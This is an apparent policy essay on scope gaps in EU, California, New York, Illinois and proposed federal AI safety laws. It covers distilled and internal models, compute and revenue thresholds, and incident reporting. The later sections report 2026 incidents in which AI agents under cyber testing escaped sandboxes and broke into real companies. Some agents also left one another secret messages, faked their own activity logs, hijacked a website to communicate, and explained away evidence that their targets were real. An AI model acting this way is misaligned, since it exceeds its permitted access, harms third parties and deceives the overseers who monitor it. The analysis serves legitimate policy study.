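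The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as first introduced in March, would have counted a "student" model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from another frontier model, the "teacher". The clause required the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher, so a developer could have disputed whether it covered a student that matched its teacher only at programming. It also applied only to supervised learning, in which a model imitates given answers, and not to reinforcement learning guided by a teacher.

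The final law has no such clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that distilled models fall outside the law's definition, but says the law still covers the most advanced developers. It does cover those developers, but its duties apply to their frontier models, so a large frontier developer can have no duties for a highly capable distilled model.

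California made a similar but less visible change to SB 53. In July 2025, the bill defined a large developer by its largest model but applied the duties to all of that developer's foundation models. A developer could leave some models out of its safety plan if it explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. In September, legislators limited the duties to models above the compute threshold. The Assembly committee lists this among several amendments made to address opponents' concerns.

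As a result, a company can keep a teacher model for its own staff and release only a student. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report on either, because it has not deployed the teacher and the student is not a frontier model. A large developer would still have duties for its internal use of the teacher. But customers would receive a model with much of the teacher's ability, without the public report that releasing the teacher would have required.

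### Computing power spent after training

A trained model can also give better answers by using more compute on each question, either to reason at length or to make many attempts and choose the best. None of the thresholds counts this run-time compute, because it is not used to train the model.

The computation used to answer a question can vary widely. The 30-billion-parameter student uses about 6×10^10 operations per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 6×10^13. If users let it make 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, the same question takes 6×10^17 operations, or 10,000 times as many. The model may solve problems this way that it cannot solve with a single short answer, but its legal status is the same in both cases.

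The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of academics that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, recognised part of this problem in June 2025. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the group's advice that policymakers monitor "rapid changes in how compute is allocated" between developing models and deploying them. The European Commission also accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

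Automated AI research makes the measure even weaker. During its six months of internal use, the example laboratory's model uses computing power to write code and test ideas for its successor. Little of that computing power counts towards the successor's training, except in the EU when the model generates training data. If this work produced a training method that needs 60% fewer operations for the same result, the laboratory could build a successor as capable as its current model with 8×10^25 operations, which is below the state threshold.

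A compute threshold can also cover too much. A badly designed training run can cross 10^26 operations and produce a mediocre model, whose developer would then have to publish a transparency report on it. This error is much less serious than covering too little, since reporting on a harmless model is mostly an inconvenience.

### Laboratories with money but few sales

The revenue threshold applies to the combined gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Investors' money does not count as revenue, so a laboratory could raise $5 billion, spend most of it on computing power and train the world's most capable model without becoming a large frontier developer, as long as it sold little.

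If the example laboratory had earned $400 million, it would still be a frontier developer. It would have to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a basic transparency report when it released a model. It would not have to write a safety framework, summarize the risks from internal use, register in New York or Illinois, or undergo an Illinois audit. It would therefore have almost no regular duties in any of the three states during the six months in which its model wrote the successor's code.

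Even the duties that remain for a smaller frontier developer would be difficult to enforce. The penalty clauses in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final version of the RAISE Act, apply when "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a document or report an incident. The Illinois General Assembly used the same limit. A smaller developer that concealed an incident would break the law, but these clauses set no fine for it. The attorneys general may have other remedies under general state law.

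The rule on affiliates brings in laboratories that belong to large technology companies, because it counts the revenue of any company that controls the laboratory. It does not count the revenue of investors without control, so a cloud computing company that supplied most of a laboratory's money and chips in return for a minority stake would normally add nothing to the laboratory's counted revenue.

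Using the previous year's revenue also delays the heavier duties. If a laboratory released its first product in January 2027 and earned $3 billion that year, it would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028. In Illinois, its first audit requirement would begin 90 days later. The delay gives a growing company time to prepare, but it is long for an industry where a laboratory may release several models a year.

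California's revenue test followed a proposal that Anthropic published in July 2025, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, which suggested a cutoff of about $100 million in annual revenue. Anthropic also suggested a possible test based on spending, with a cutoff of about $1 billion a year on research and development or on capital equipment, but legislators did not adopt one. A spending test would have covered a rich laboratory with no customers, the kind most likely to use its best model only internally.

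### How the thresholds changed

| Date | Bill | Test of size |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million; or fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 |
| March 2025 | New York RAISE Act, as introduced | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million, or a distilled model; developer's total training cost over $100 million |
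| Early July 2025 | California SB 53 | A developer with at least one model above 10^26 operations |
| Mid-July 2025 | SB 53, committee amendments | The same, plus revenue above $100 million |
| September 2025 | SB 53, final | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| March 2026 | RAISE Act, final | As in SB 53 |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 |

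The threshold for the number of operations has barely changed since 2024, but the financial test has changed completely. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill measured what a model's computing power would cost at average cloud prices when training began. This treated laboratories that owned their chips the same as those that rented them.

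A cost test leaves out larger training runs as computing power gets cheaper. Suppose a chip sustains 4×10^14 operations a second during training and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the rent fell to $1.40, the same run would cost about $97 million, which is below the $100 million threshold in SB 1047, and the model would not be covered. Under that bill, a state body could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

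SB 1047 would also have covered some companies that modify other developers' models. A company that used at least 3×10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on its own duties. The later state laws have no equivalent rule, which is partly why a model can now count as a frontier model under those laws even if no company counts as its frontier developer.

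The first version of New York's act also used a spending threshold. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill that both houses passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing power for frontier models. A laboratory with no sales would have been covered once it had spent that much. In 2026 the legislature rewrote the act to follow California's law and replaced the spending threshold with a revenue threshold, which exempted such a laboratory from most of the act's duties.

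The committee's reasons for adding a revenue test to SB 53 are somewhat inconsistent. In its July analysis, the committee cites the Working Group's conclusion that training compute alone is an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate. It presents the revenue test as a response and explains that the test would protect smaller start-ups. But an added condition can only narrow the law's scope, so the test does nothing about dangerous models that the compute threshold misses, which were a large part of the concern about relying on compute.

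The increase from $100 million to $500 million came with other concessions. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also created the lighter set of duties for frontier developers with less revenue. Companies between the two figures therefore remained covered, but only by the duties that require them to disclose the least about how they manage risk.

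### Whether a narrow scope makes sense

The main argument for a narrow scope is in SB 53's findings, which say that legislators wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A start-up with 20 employees would find it much harder than Google to write a safety framework, review it every year and assess catastrophic risks every quarter. If the start-up's model is well behind the best ones, the public also gains less from those documents, because any new danger is likely to appear first in a more advanced model.

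Compute also has practical advantages over other measures. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure of a model's abilities until it exists. The Working Group thought that compute might still be the most attractive measure of its kind, because the size and cost of a data set are hard to compare between developers. It recommended using compute, if at all, as an initial filter to identify companies for closer examination with little effort. In the three states, by contrast, the law does not apply to a company that the filter misses, so that company gets no further examination.

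Governor Newsom made the best-known criticism of size thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and adds the revenue test. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and a mistake about scope does less damage when the duties are light, which helps reconcile the two decisions. But his objection to SB 1047's scope applies at least as strongly to SB 53's.

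The legislature's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Waiting is reasonable if dangerous abilities spread slowly from the leading developers to others, but less so if distillation and better training methods bring those abilities to models below the threshold within a year or two, since each of these laws took many months to pass.

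Leaving out small companies is easier to defend than leaving out small models. An exemption spares a start-up costs that it may be unable to afford. A large laboratory already has safety staff, a framework and a testing programme, so applying them to its most capable student models would cost comparatively little. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required roughly that, and the case for abandoning this approach seems weak.

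### Specialised models

The three state laws cover only foundation models, so a specialised model can use any amount of computing power without counting as a frontier model. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have a similar limit. The federal order that President Trump revoked in 2025 was an exception because it set a separate, much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

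Under the heading of risks from frontier models, the Assembly committee's September analysis describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours, the system had proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons. It only designed molecules, so it would not meet the definition of a foundation model. The experiment is good evidence that AI can be dangerous in chemistry, but it gives little support to a law limited to general models.

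There is still a reason to treat specialised models separately. A general model gives an untrained person instructions in ordinary language, while a molecule-design tool needs a user who understands its output and can make the substance. Laws on dangerous chemicals and pathogens also continue to apply. For a laboratory, the more likely problem is a general model just below the threshold operating a specialised tool. Neither would be a frontier model, and the state laws do not add their training compute together.

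### Universities and public bodies

New York exempts academic research on AI models at its universities. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium through which the state's universities share a large computing centre, and the consortium's associated institute. The exemption for Empire AI is broader because it applies to any kind of work.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no academic exemption. Illinois has none either, though its definition of a "person" includes only nongovernmental organisations. A state university might argue that the law doesn't cover it because it is a government body, but a private one such as Northwestern could not. New York's definition has the same limit.

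The university exemption in New York's law narrowed between the first and final versions. The original exemption applied to accredited universities anywhere and to academic research of any kind. The final one applies only to universities in New York State, and only to research "regarding artificial intelligence models", so a university that trained a frontier model mainly to do chemistry might not qualify.

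The bill as introduced also covered the case of a university training a model and then handing it to a company. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient became the large developer and took over the duties. The rule applied to any seller but mattered most for exempt ones. However, if a university kept even a licence to use the model, the recipient would have had no duties.

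The final act dropped that rule. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, so a company that only buys a finished one does not qualify. The registration rule on changes of ownership does not make the buyer a developer either. In theory, a company could acquire a frontier model from an exempt university and sell access to it without ever publishing a transparency report. But if the university had trained the model for the company, the state could argue that the work was not academic research and that the university itself had duties.

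For now this gap is mostly theoretical, because nearly every university lacks the budget for a training run of more than 10^26 operations. If a university outside New York did complete one, the revenue test could classify it oddly. Large research universities take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If those sums count as gross revenue, a private university in California would be a large frontier developer from the start, while a commercial laboratory with billions from investors and no sales would not.

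### Open-source models

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of some open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Legislators evidently thought that publishing the model provides much of the information that the documents would contain.

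The exemption defines "open" more narrowly than many people do. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, or if it imposes special conditions on companies with many users. The exemption also does not cover models that pose systemic risk. A laboratory that published the 300-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would therefore have all the duties, while the open 30-billion-parameter student model would normally qualify for the exemption.

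The three state laws have no open-source exemption. Publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deployment, so it requires a transparency report. But the laws do not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whether or not their weights are published. A developer cannot recall published weights if the model later proves dangerous, and anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards with a small amount of further training, far below any threshold.

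### Who can change the thresholds

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation by the Parliament and Council. It can also classify an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a panel of scientists can alert it to such models. The Working Group's report, as quoted by the Assembly committee, lists criteria for this classification from Annex XIII of the Act, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set, results on capability tests and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission could therefore classify a highly capable student model as posing systemic risk, although several of these criteria would be hard to apply to a model with no outside users.

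California considered giving a state official similar power. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, the attorney general would have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation, but could not have extended it to less wealthy developers or those well behind the frontier. If such developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to propose a separate solution to the legislature.

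The final law replaced this power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology on the definitions that depend on size. The department must consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and consider international and federal thresholds. It must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Only the legislature can change the law in response to the advice.

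These instructions favour compute and revenue, which are simple and predictable. Measures of capability are less simple and predictable, and a company's own tests are hard for outsiders to verify. The Assembly committee nevertheless expected that the department might recommend capability-based criteria, and noted that the compute needed to train a catastrophically dangerous model may fall as training becomes more efficient.

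The statute's stated aim could instead lead the department to recommend a higher threshold. The department must recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and to "well-resourced" developers. If the leading laboratories moved to 10^28 operations, it could recommend raising the threshold, which would exempt older models even if they were as dangerous as before. The department has no instruction to look for dangerous models behind the frontier, as the attorney general would have had under the earlier bill.

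New York and Illinois will conduct their own reviews later. New York's office must include any recommended changes in annual reports starting in January 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency must do the same by January 2029. New York's office probably cannot use its rule-making power to change a number the legislature wrote into the definition.

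## Have laboratories used the gaps?

Laboratories have done important work that these laws did not cover or covered only lightly, but there appears to be no public evidence that a laboratory arranged its work to stay outside a law. If a model breaks into a stranger's computers during a test and no statute requires a report, the gap matters whether or not anyone planned around it. Evidence of planning would be a change that a company made because of a law, such as delaying a model's release, running it in a different place, relabeling it or having a separate subsidiary own it.

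Suppose the example laboratory blocked its Paris engineers' access to the model in July 2026, a few weeks before the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The date alone would hint that the AI Act was the reason. An internal email citing the Act would be strong evidence, and a record of a security scare that week would be evidence against it, but outsiders would probably see neither.

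### Models at work before release

Laboratories were keeping trained models internal for long periods before any of the AI laws compared here took effect. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) says the company spent the intervening months testing and improving the model. OpenAI cannot have been waiting in order to avoid laws that were not yet in force.

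More recent evidence comes from statements by company leaders. As Kwon and Casper report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's internal code and that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. These statements show that automated AI research is both a current practice and a goal. They don't show how much of it involves unreleased models, and a company whose engineers use a model it already sells is not using the gaps in these laws.

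METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has studied this more systematically. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 estimated that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the project, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR had technical access to their models, reviewed non-public information about model capabilities and company safeguards, and wrote a private report for each company.

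The figure is limited evidence about scope. The four companies agreed to take part on negotiated terms, and companies with more to hide could decline. METR was assessing the risk of losing control of a model, not compliance with any law. The two-month lead also measures how far ahead the internal models are, not how heavily staff rely on them. Still, it matters for California's quarterly summaries of internal risks, because a company could use a model internally for two months and release it before the next summary was due.

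By late 2026, companies were publishing results from models that outsiders could not use. The Record's "AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say" (December 2026) describes cryptography results from an internal Claude model. GeekRadar's "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere" (December 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model's disproof of a major conjecture in topology. Under the state laws, publishing a proof does not deploy the model that found it, because readers receive only the output. The company therefore does not have to issue a transparency report, although California's rules on internal use still apply. These announcements are weak evidence of avoidance, since a company trying to hide a model from regulators would be unlikely to publicize it.

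### The tests that reached real systems

The gaps began to matter in practice in mid-2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The models were looking for the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet, but had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure what they could do. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public.

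OpenAI had earlier warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which summarises the company's technical report, says an internal team noticed models reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

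Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and now counts four incidents. They involved an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (the models' tendency to behave as intended). It later withdrew that judgment and concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

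OpenAI later reported other incidents in tests by outside partners, one of them also caused by a misconfigured environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta has since disclosed a similar intrusion. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a company tested its models before release to avoid a legal duty. Developers test at that stage because they do not yet know what the models can do.

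### How each law would classify the tests

| Law | Exempt testing? | Real-world testing? | Internal use? | Reportable incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, for an unreleased model | Probably not, as the contact was accidental | Possibly, if staff in the EU used the model | Unclear for an unreleased model, more likely for a released one |
| California SB 53 | No such exemption | Not a category in the law | Probably | No, according to a state official |
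| New York and Illinois | No such exemption for companies | Not a category in either law | Probably | Not in force in 2026, but same definition as California |

In the EU, Article 2(8), which exempts development work before release, seems to fit best. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, applies the exemption to the attack because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. The Next Web reaches a similar result through Article 55, which requires companies to report serious incidents. That duty begins when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI says the main driver of the intrusion was an internal research model that it never put on the market.

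Both analyses concentrate on the unreleased model, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and Fortune (2026) described it as newly released when the story broke. If OpenAI had already released Sol in Europe when the agents attacked, Article 2(8) no longer exempted work on that model, and the company had to report any serious incident involving it. It would be odd for the reporting duty to depend on the less capable model. Recital 97 could also bring the unreleased model under the Act if staff in the EU had been using it.

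The Act's category of testing in real-world conditions does not fit this case well, because OpenAI was trying to keep the models away from real systems. Under Bizzaro and Napolitano's stricter view, the exemption would still have ended as soon as the agents reached real servers. But a hacking evaluation is not obviously one of the high-risk cases covered by the rules on real-world testing.

OpenAI has reported at least one other incident to the EU. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed that the company filed a report about agents that had taken over a dormant German website to exchange messages. The filing suggests that OpenAI thought the Act might apply to its agents, but it may have been a precaution, and it does not settle what the law required. The incident took place in the spring, and a Commission spokesperson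 would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline of "without undue delay".

California has no exemption for testing, so the main question there is whether the attack was a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena rule out the kinds that require actual harm, which leaves only the kind in which a model deceives its developer. In July it was unclear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. It was also doubtful that the event showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the damage was small and nobody was hurt.

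The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads it more broadly and says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the deception arguably fell outside the exclusion, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on a set task and did not plan for an attack on a real company.

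On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Later that month, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published an investigation which found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like using deception to subvert a developer's monitoring, so the argument that a reportable incident occurred is stronger now than when Snow spoke. The condition about catastrophic risk is still open to dispute, and the state does not appear to have publicly revised its view.

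Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify. The company found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence, and the harm fell far short of the other categories, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. But the incidents do show a weakness in California's reporting deadline, which runs from the day of discovery. In July, Anthropic found incidents that dated back to April, and in August it found one from January. A company that never searched its logs would not discover such incidents, so the deadline would never begin.

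Legislators chose this narrow duty. According to the California State Assembly analysis, one late amendment to SB 53 limited certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. Another removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosures and made them confidential. SB 53 still covered the tests in part, because a large developer had to follow its published framework while it ran them. But the developer could apparently lose control of a model in this way without having to tell the state.

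### Complaints and enforcement

The earliest known allegation under SB 53 concerned a released model. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special protection at that level against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research.

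OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, responded that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

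The statute plainly covered both the company and the model, so the dispute is about the scope of a rule that OpenAI wrote for itself. Having written the rule gives the company an advantage when the wording is unclear. Another late amendment protects statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which would also help OpenAI if the state accused it of misleading the public. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to be no public outcome.

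California acted more openly after the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that the state announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The Next Web reports that 15 other states told OpenAI to preserve documents and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena.

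California sued OpenAI in November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, ignored or missed signs of escape, misled the public about its safeguards, and failed to comply with its own internal policies.

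No court has ruled on these allegations yet. The state's choice of law is still informative because neither unfair competition nor nuisance depends on whether a company has released a model. The state can therefore challenge conduct during training and testing without first showing that it falls within SB 53's definitions. The unfair competition law also lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so a violation of SB 53 could still support its case. In the complaint's opening paragraphs, the state blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, but it does not accuse OpenAI of arranging its tests to avoid regulation.

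### What company frameworks say about internal models

A company's own framework can apply before it releases a model. According to Fortune, OpenAI's published policies define a "critical" level of risk at which the company pledged to pause developing a model. Several safety experts told the magazine in July that the models behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have reached that level. SB 53 can make such a pledge binding, although the law doesn't itself require a pause.

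The pledge had some effect the following month. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that an upcoming model, Astra, reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that OpenAI paused some internal work on it until it had stronger security in place. Only OpenAI could say how much work it paused. The company also said the stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests that they applied to internal work as well as to the eventual product.

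But companies can weaken these promises. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found in its safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause if their models approached certain limits. Since SB 53 allows such changes, a company can change the scope of its own duties for internal models, but it must do so publicly.

Anthropic has also tightened its rules for outside testers, who must now meet certain requirements before running pre-release models without cyber safeguards. The state laws largely do not cover this testing.

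### Signs of planning

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had delayed the release of its Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices. The delay also postponed the transparency report that California requires on release, but the very public security failure OpenAI had just suffered is a better explanation than a wish to put off the report. OpenAI also still had to follow California's rules on internal use while it held the model back.

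A change in how OpenAI described one of its models is harder to interpret. OpenAI first called the more capable model in the Hugging Face attack a "pre-release" model. A week later, OpenAI (2026) stated that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved, and The Next Web's account of the technical report describes the more capable model as an internal research model. The difference matters in the EU because a company has a better argument that it owes no duties for a model if it never intends to market it. But OpenAI also had an obvious reason to reassure customers about its next product, and the later description may be more accurate. A document showing that lawyers had asked for the change would alter this assessment.

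There appears to be no public evidence that any laboratory has used its location or corporate structure to escape one of these laws, for example by moving a training run, cutting off a European office's access or setting up a subsidiary.

OpenAI's lobbying is weak evidence against deliberate use of the gap. In August it asked California to require monitoring of new models while developers train and evaluate them, the stage at which the July attack happened. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that existing disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the attack. A company that valued its freedom from reporting would not normally ask a legislature to remove it. But Darren Kimura, chief executive of a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, so the request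 does not prove good intentions.

The lack of evidence is less meaningful because outsiders have limited information. California's summaries of internal risks and the AI Office's discussions with companies are not public. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". KQED notes that other developers' silence does not show that they have had no similar incidents.

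The lawsuit gives an idea of how much can stay hidden. OpenAI had publicly described a handful of incidents, but according to the state's complaint, it told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. "Lost control" may cover many trivial cases, and the state says OpenAI has refused to provide details of all of them. Even so, the number became public only because the state investigated and sued.

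Invited investigators also see only part of the record. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although staff had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They could describe what the agents did, but not whether managers had considered a legal duty and decided it did not apply. Anthropic's broader agreement with METR includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Its initial term was eight weeks, which the two sides can extend.

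Leaks provide some check on laboratories' use of the gaps. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, and employees with such concerns might well reveal a scheme to avoid the law if they knew of one. They would be less likely to know about a decision that a few lawyers and executives made in private, especially if its only visible result was that an office lost access to a model. Contractors who learned of such a decision would also take a greater risk than employees by speaking up, because legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections.

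## How could the gaps be closed, and at what cost?

For the example laboratory, a federal law that expressly covered internal use would close the most important gaps, because the company's duties would no longer depend on which state or office its engineers work in. Legislators could also make the duties start when training begins or when a model reaches a certain capability, regulate the company as a whole, narrow the research exemptions, or require companies to register. Members of Congress have included parts of most of these options in bills since September 2025. None appears to have become law, and any that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

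### A broad duty and a narrow ban

The oldest of these bills is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce would have to take part, even if they had only taken steps to start a training run. The bill has no revenue test and is not limited to general models. Unlike New York's law, it would also cover a company that bought a finished model from a university.

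The bill's ban on deploying such a system without taking part is much narrower, because it covers only access "outside the custody of the developer" and so never applies to an internal model. But the fine of at least $1 million a day also applies to a developer that breaks the duty to take part. If the Energy Department asked the example laboratory for its model's weights and the company refused, the company would owe the fine even though no customer had seen the model. Kwon and Casper therefore go too far when they write, in their comparison of the rules, that such internal systems have no enforcement mechanism.

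But the department would have to know about the model before it could ask. The bill also doesn't explain what taking part involves before a request arrives, so a company could argue that it had no duties until then. The sponsors did have work like the example laboratory's in mind, since the bill would require the department to report to Congress on tested systems' "automated AI development capabilities". According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Senate's latest action was to refer the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced.

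### Naming internal use

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks covering the risks of internal use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July and no later action.

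The FRONTIER Act keeps the states' definition of deployment, so a company that gives a model only to its employees has not deployed it. Separate clauses cover internal use more strictly than the state laws do. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before deciding "whether to internally utilize such model". Because the bill drops the word "extensively", a developer could not avoid the review by setting a high bar for extensive use. The developer would also send the Commerce Department a summary of internal risks every three months, and could change that schedule only with the department's agreement.

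The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, renewable on a new finding. A company that disobeyed an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed one could go to prison for up to ten years.

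Powers like this had seemed to be losing support. In June, CSIS found that none of the newer state bills it compared had kept the shutdown provision of California's SB 1047. But after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

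The FRONTIER Act would also have covered the July attack more clearly than California's law did. California's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The federal bill drops that condition. A developer would have 72 hours to report once it had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so the bill would leave open California's gap for companies that do not search their logs.

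The argument for naming internal use in AI laws is that it extends existing safety work to models that can do the same harm when their developers use them internally as when customers use them. Kwon and Casper observe that developers already apply security and safety measures to the systems they sell, so covering comparable internal systems would not require a new kind of regulation.

The main difficulty is deciding when internal use begins. The FRONTIER Act does not define the term. Testing a model is a kind of use, so a company could not follow a rule that required it to review test results before any use. Kwon and Casper suggest defining internal use by function, such as whether the company relies on the model's work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. This rule would target the right activities, but regulators would depend on the company's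 own description of what the model does.

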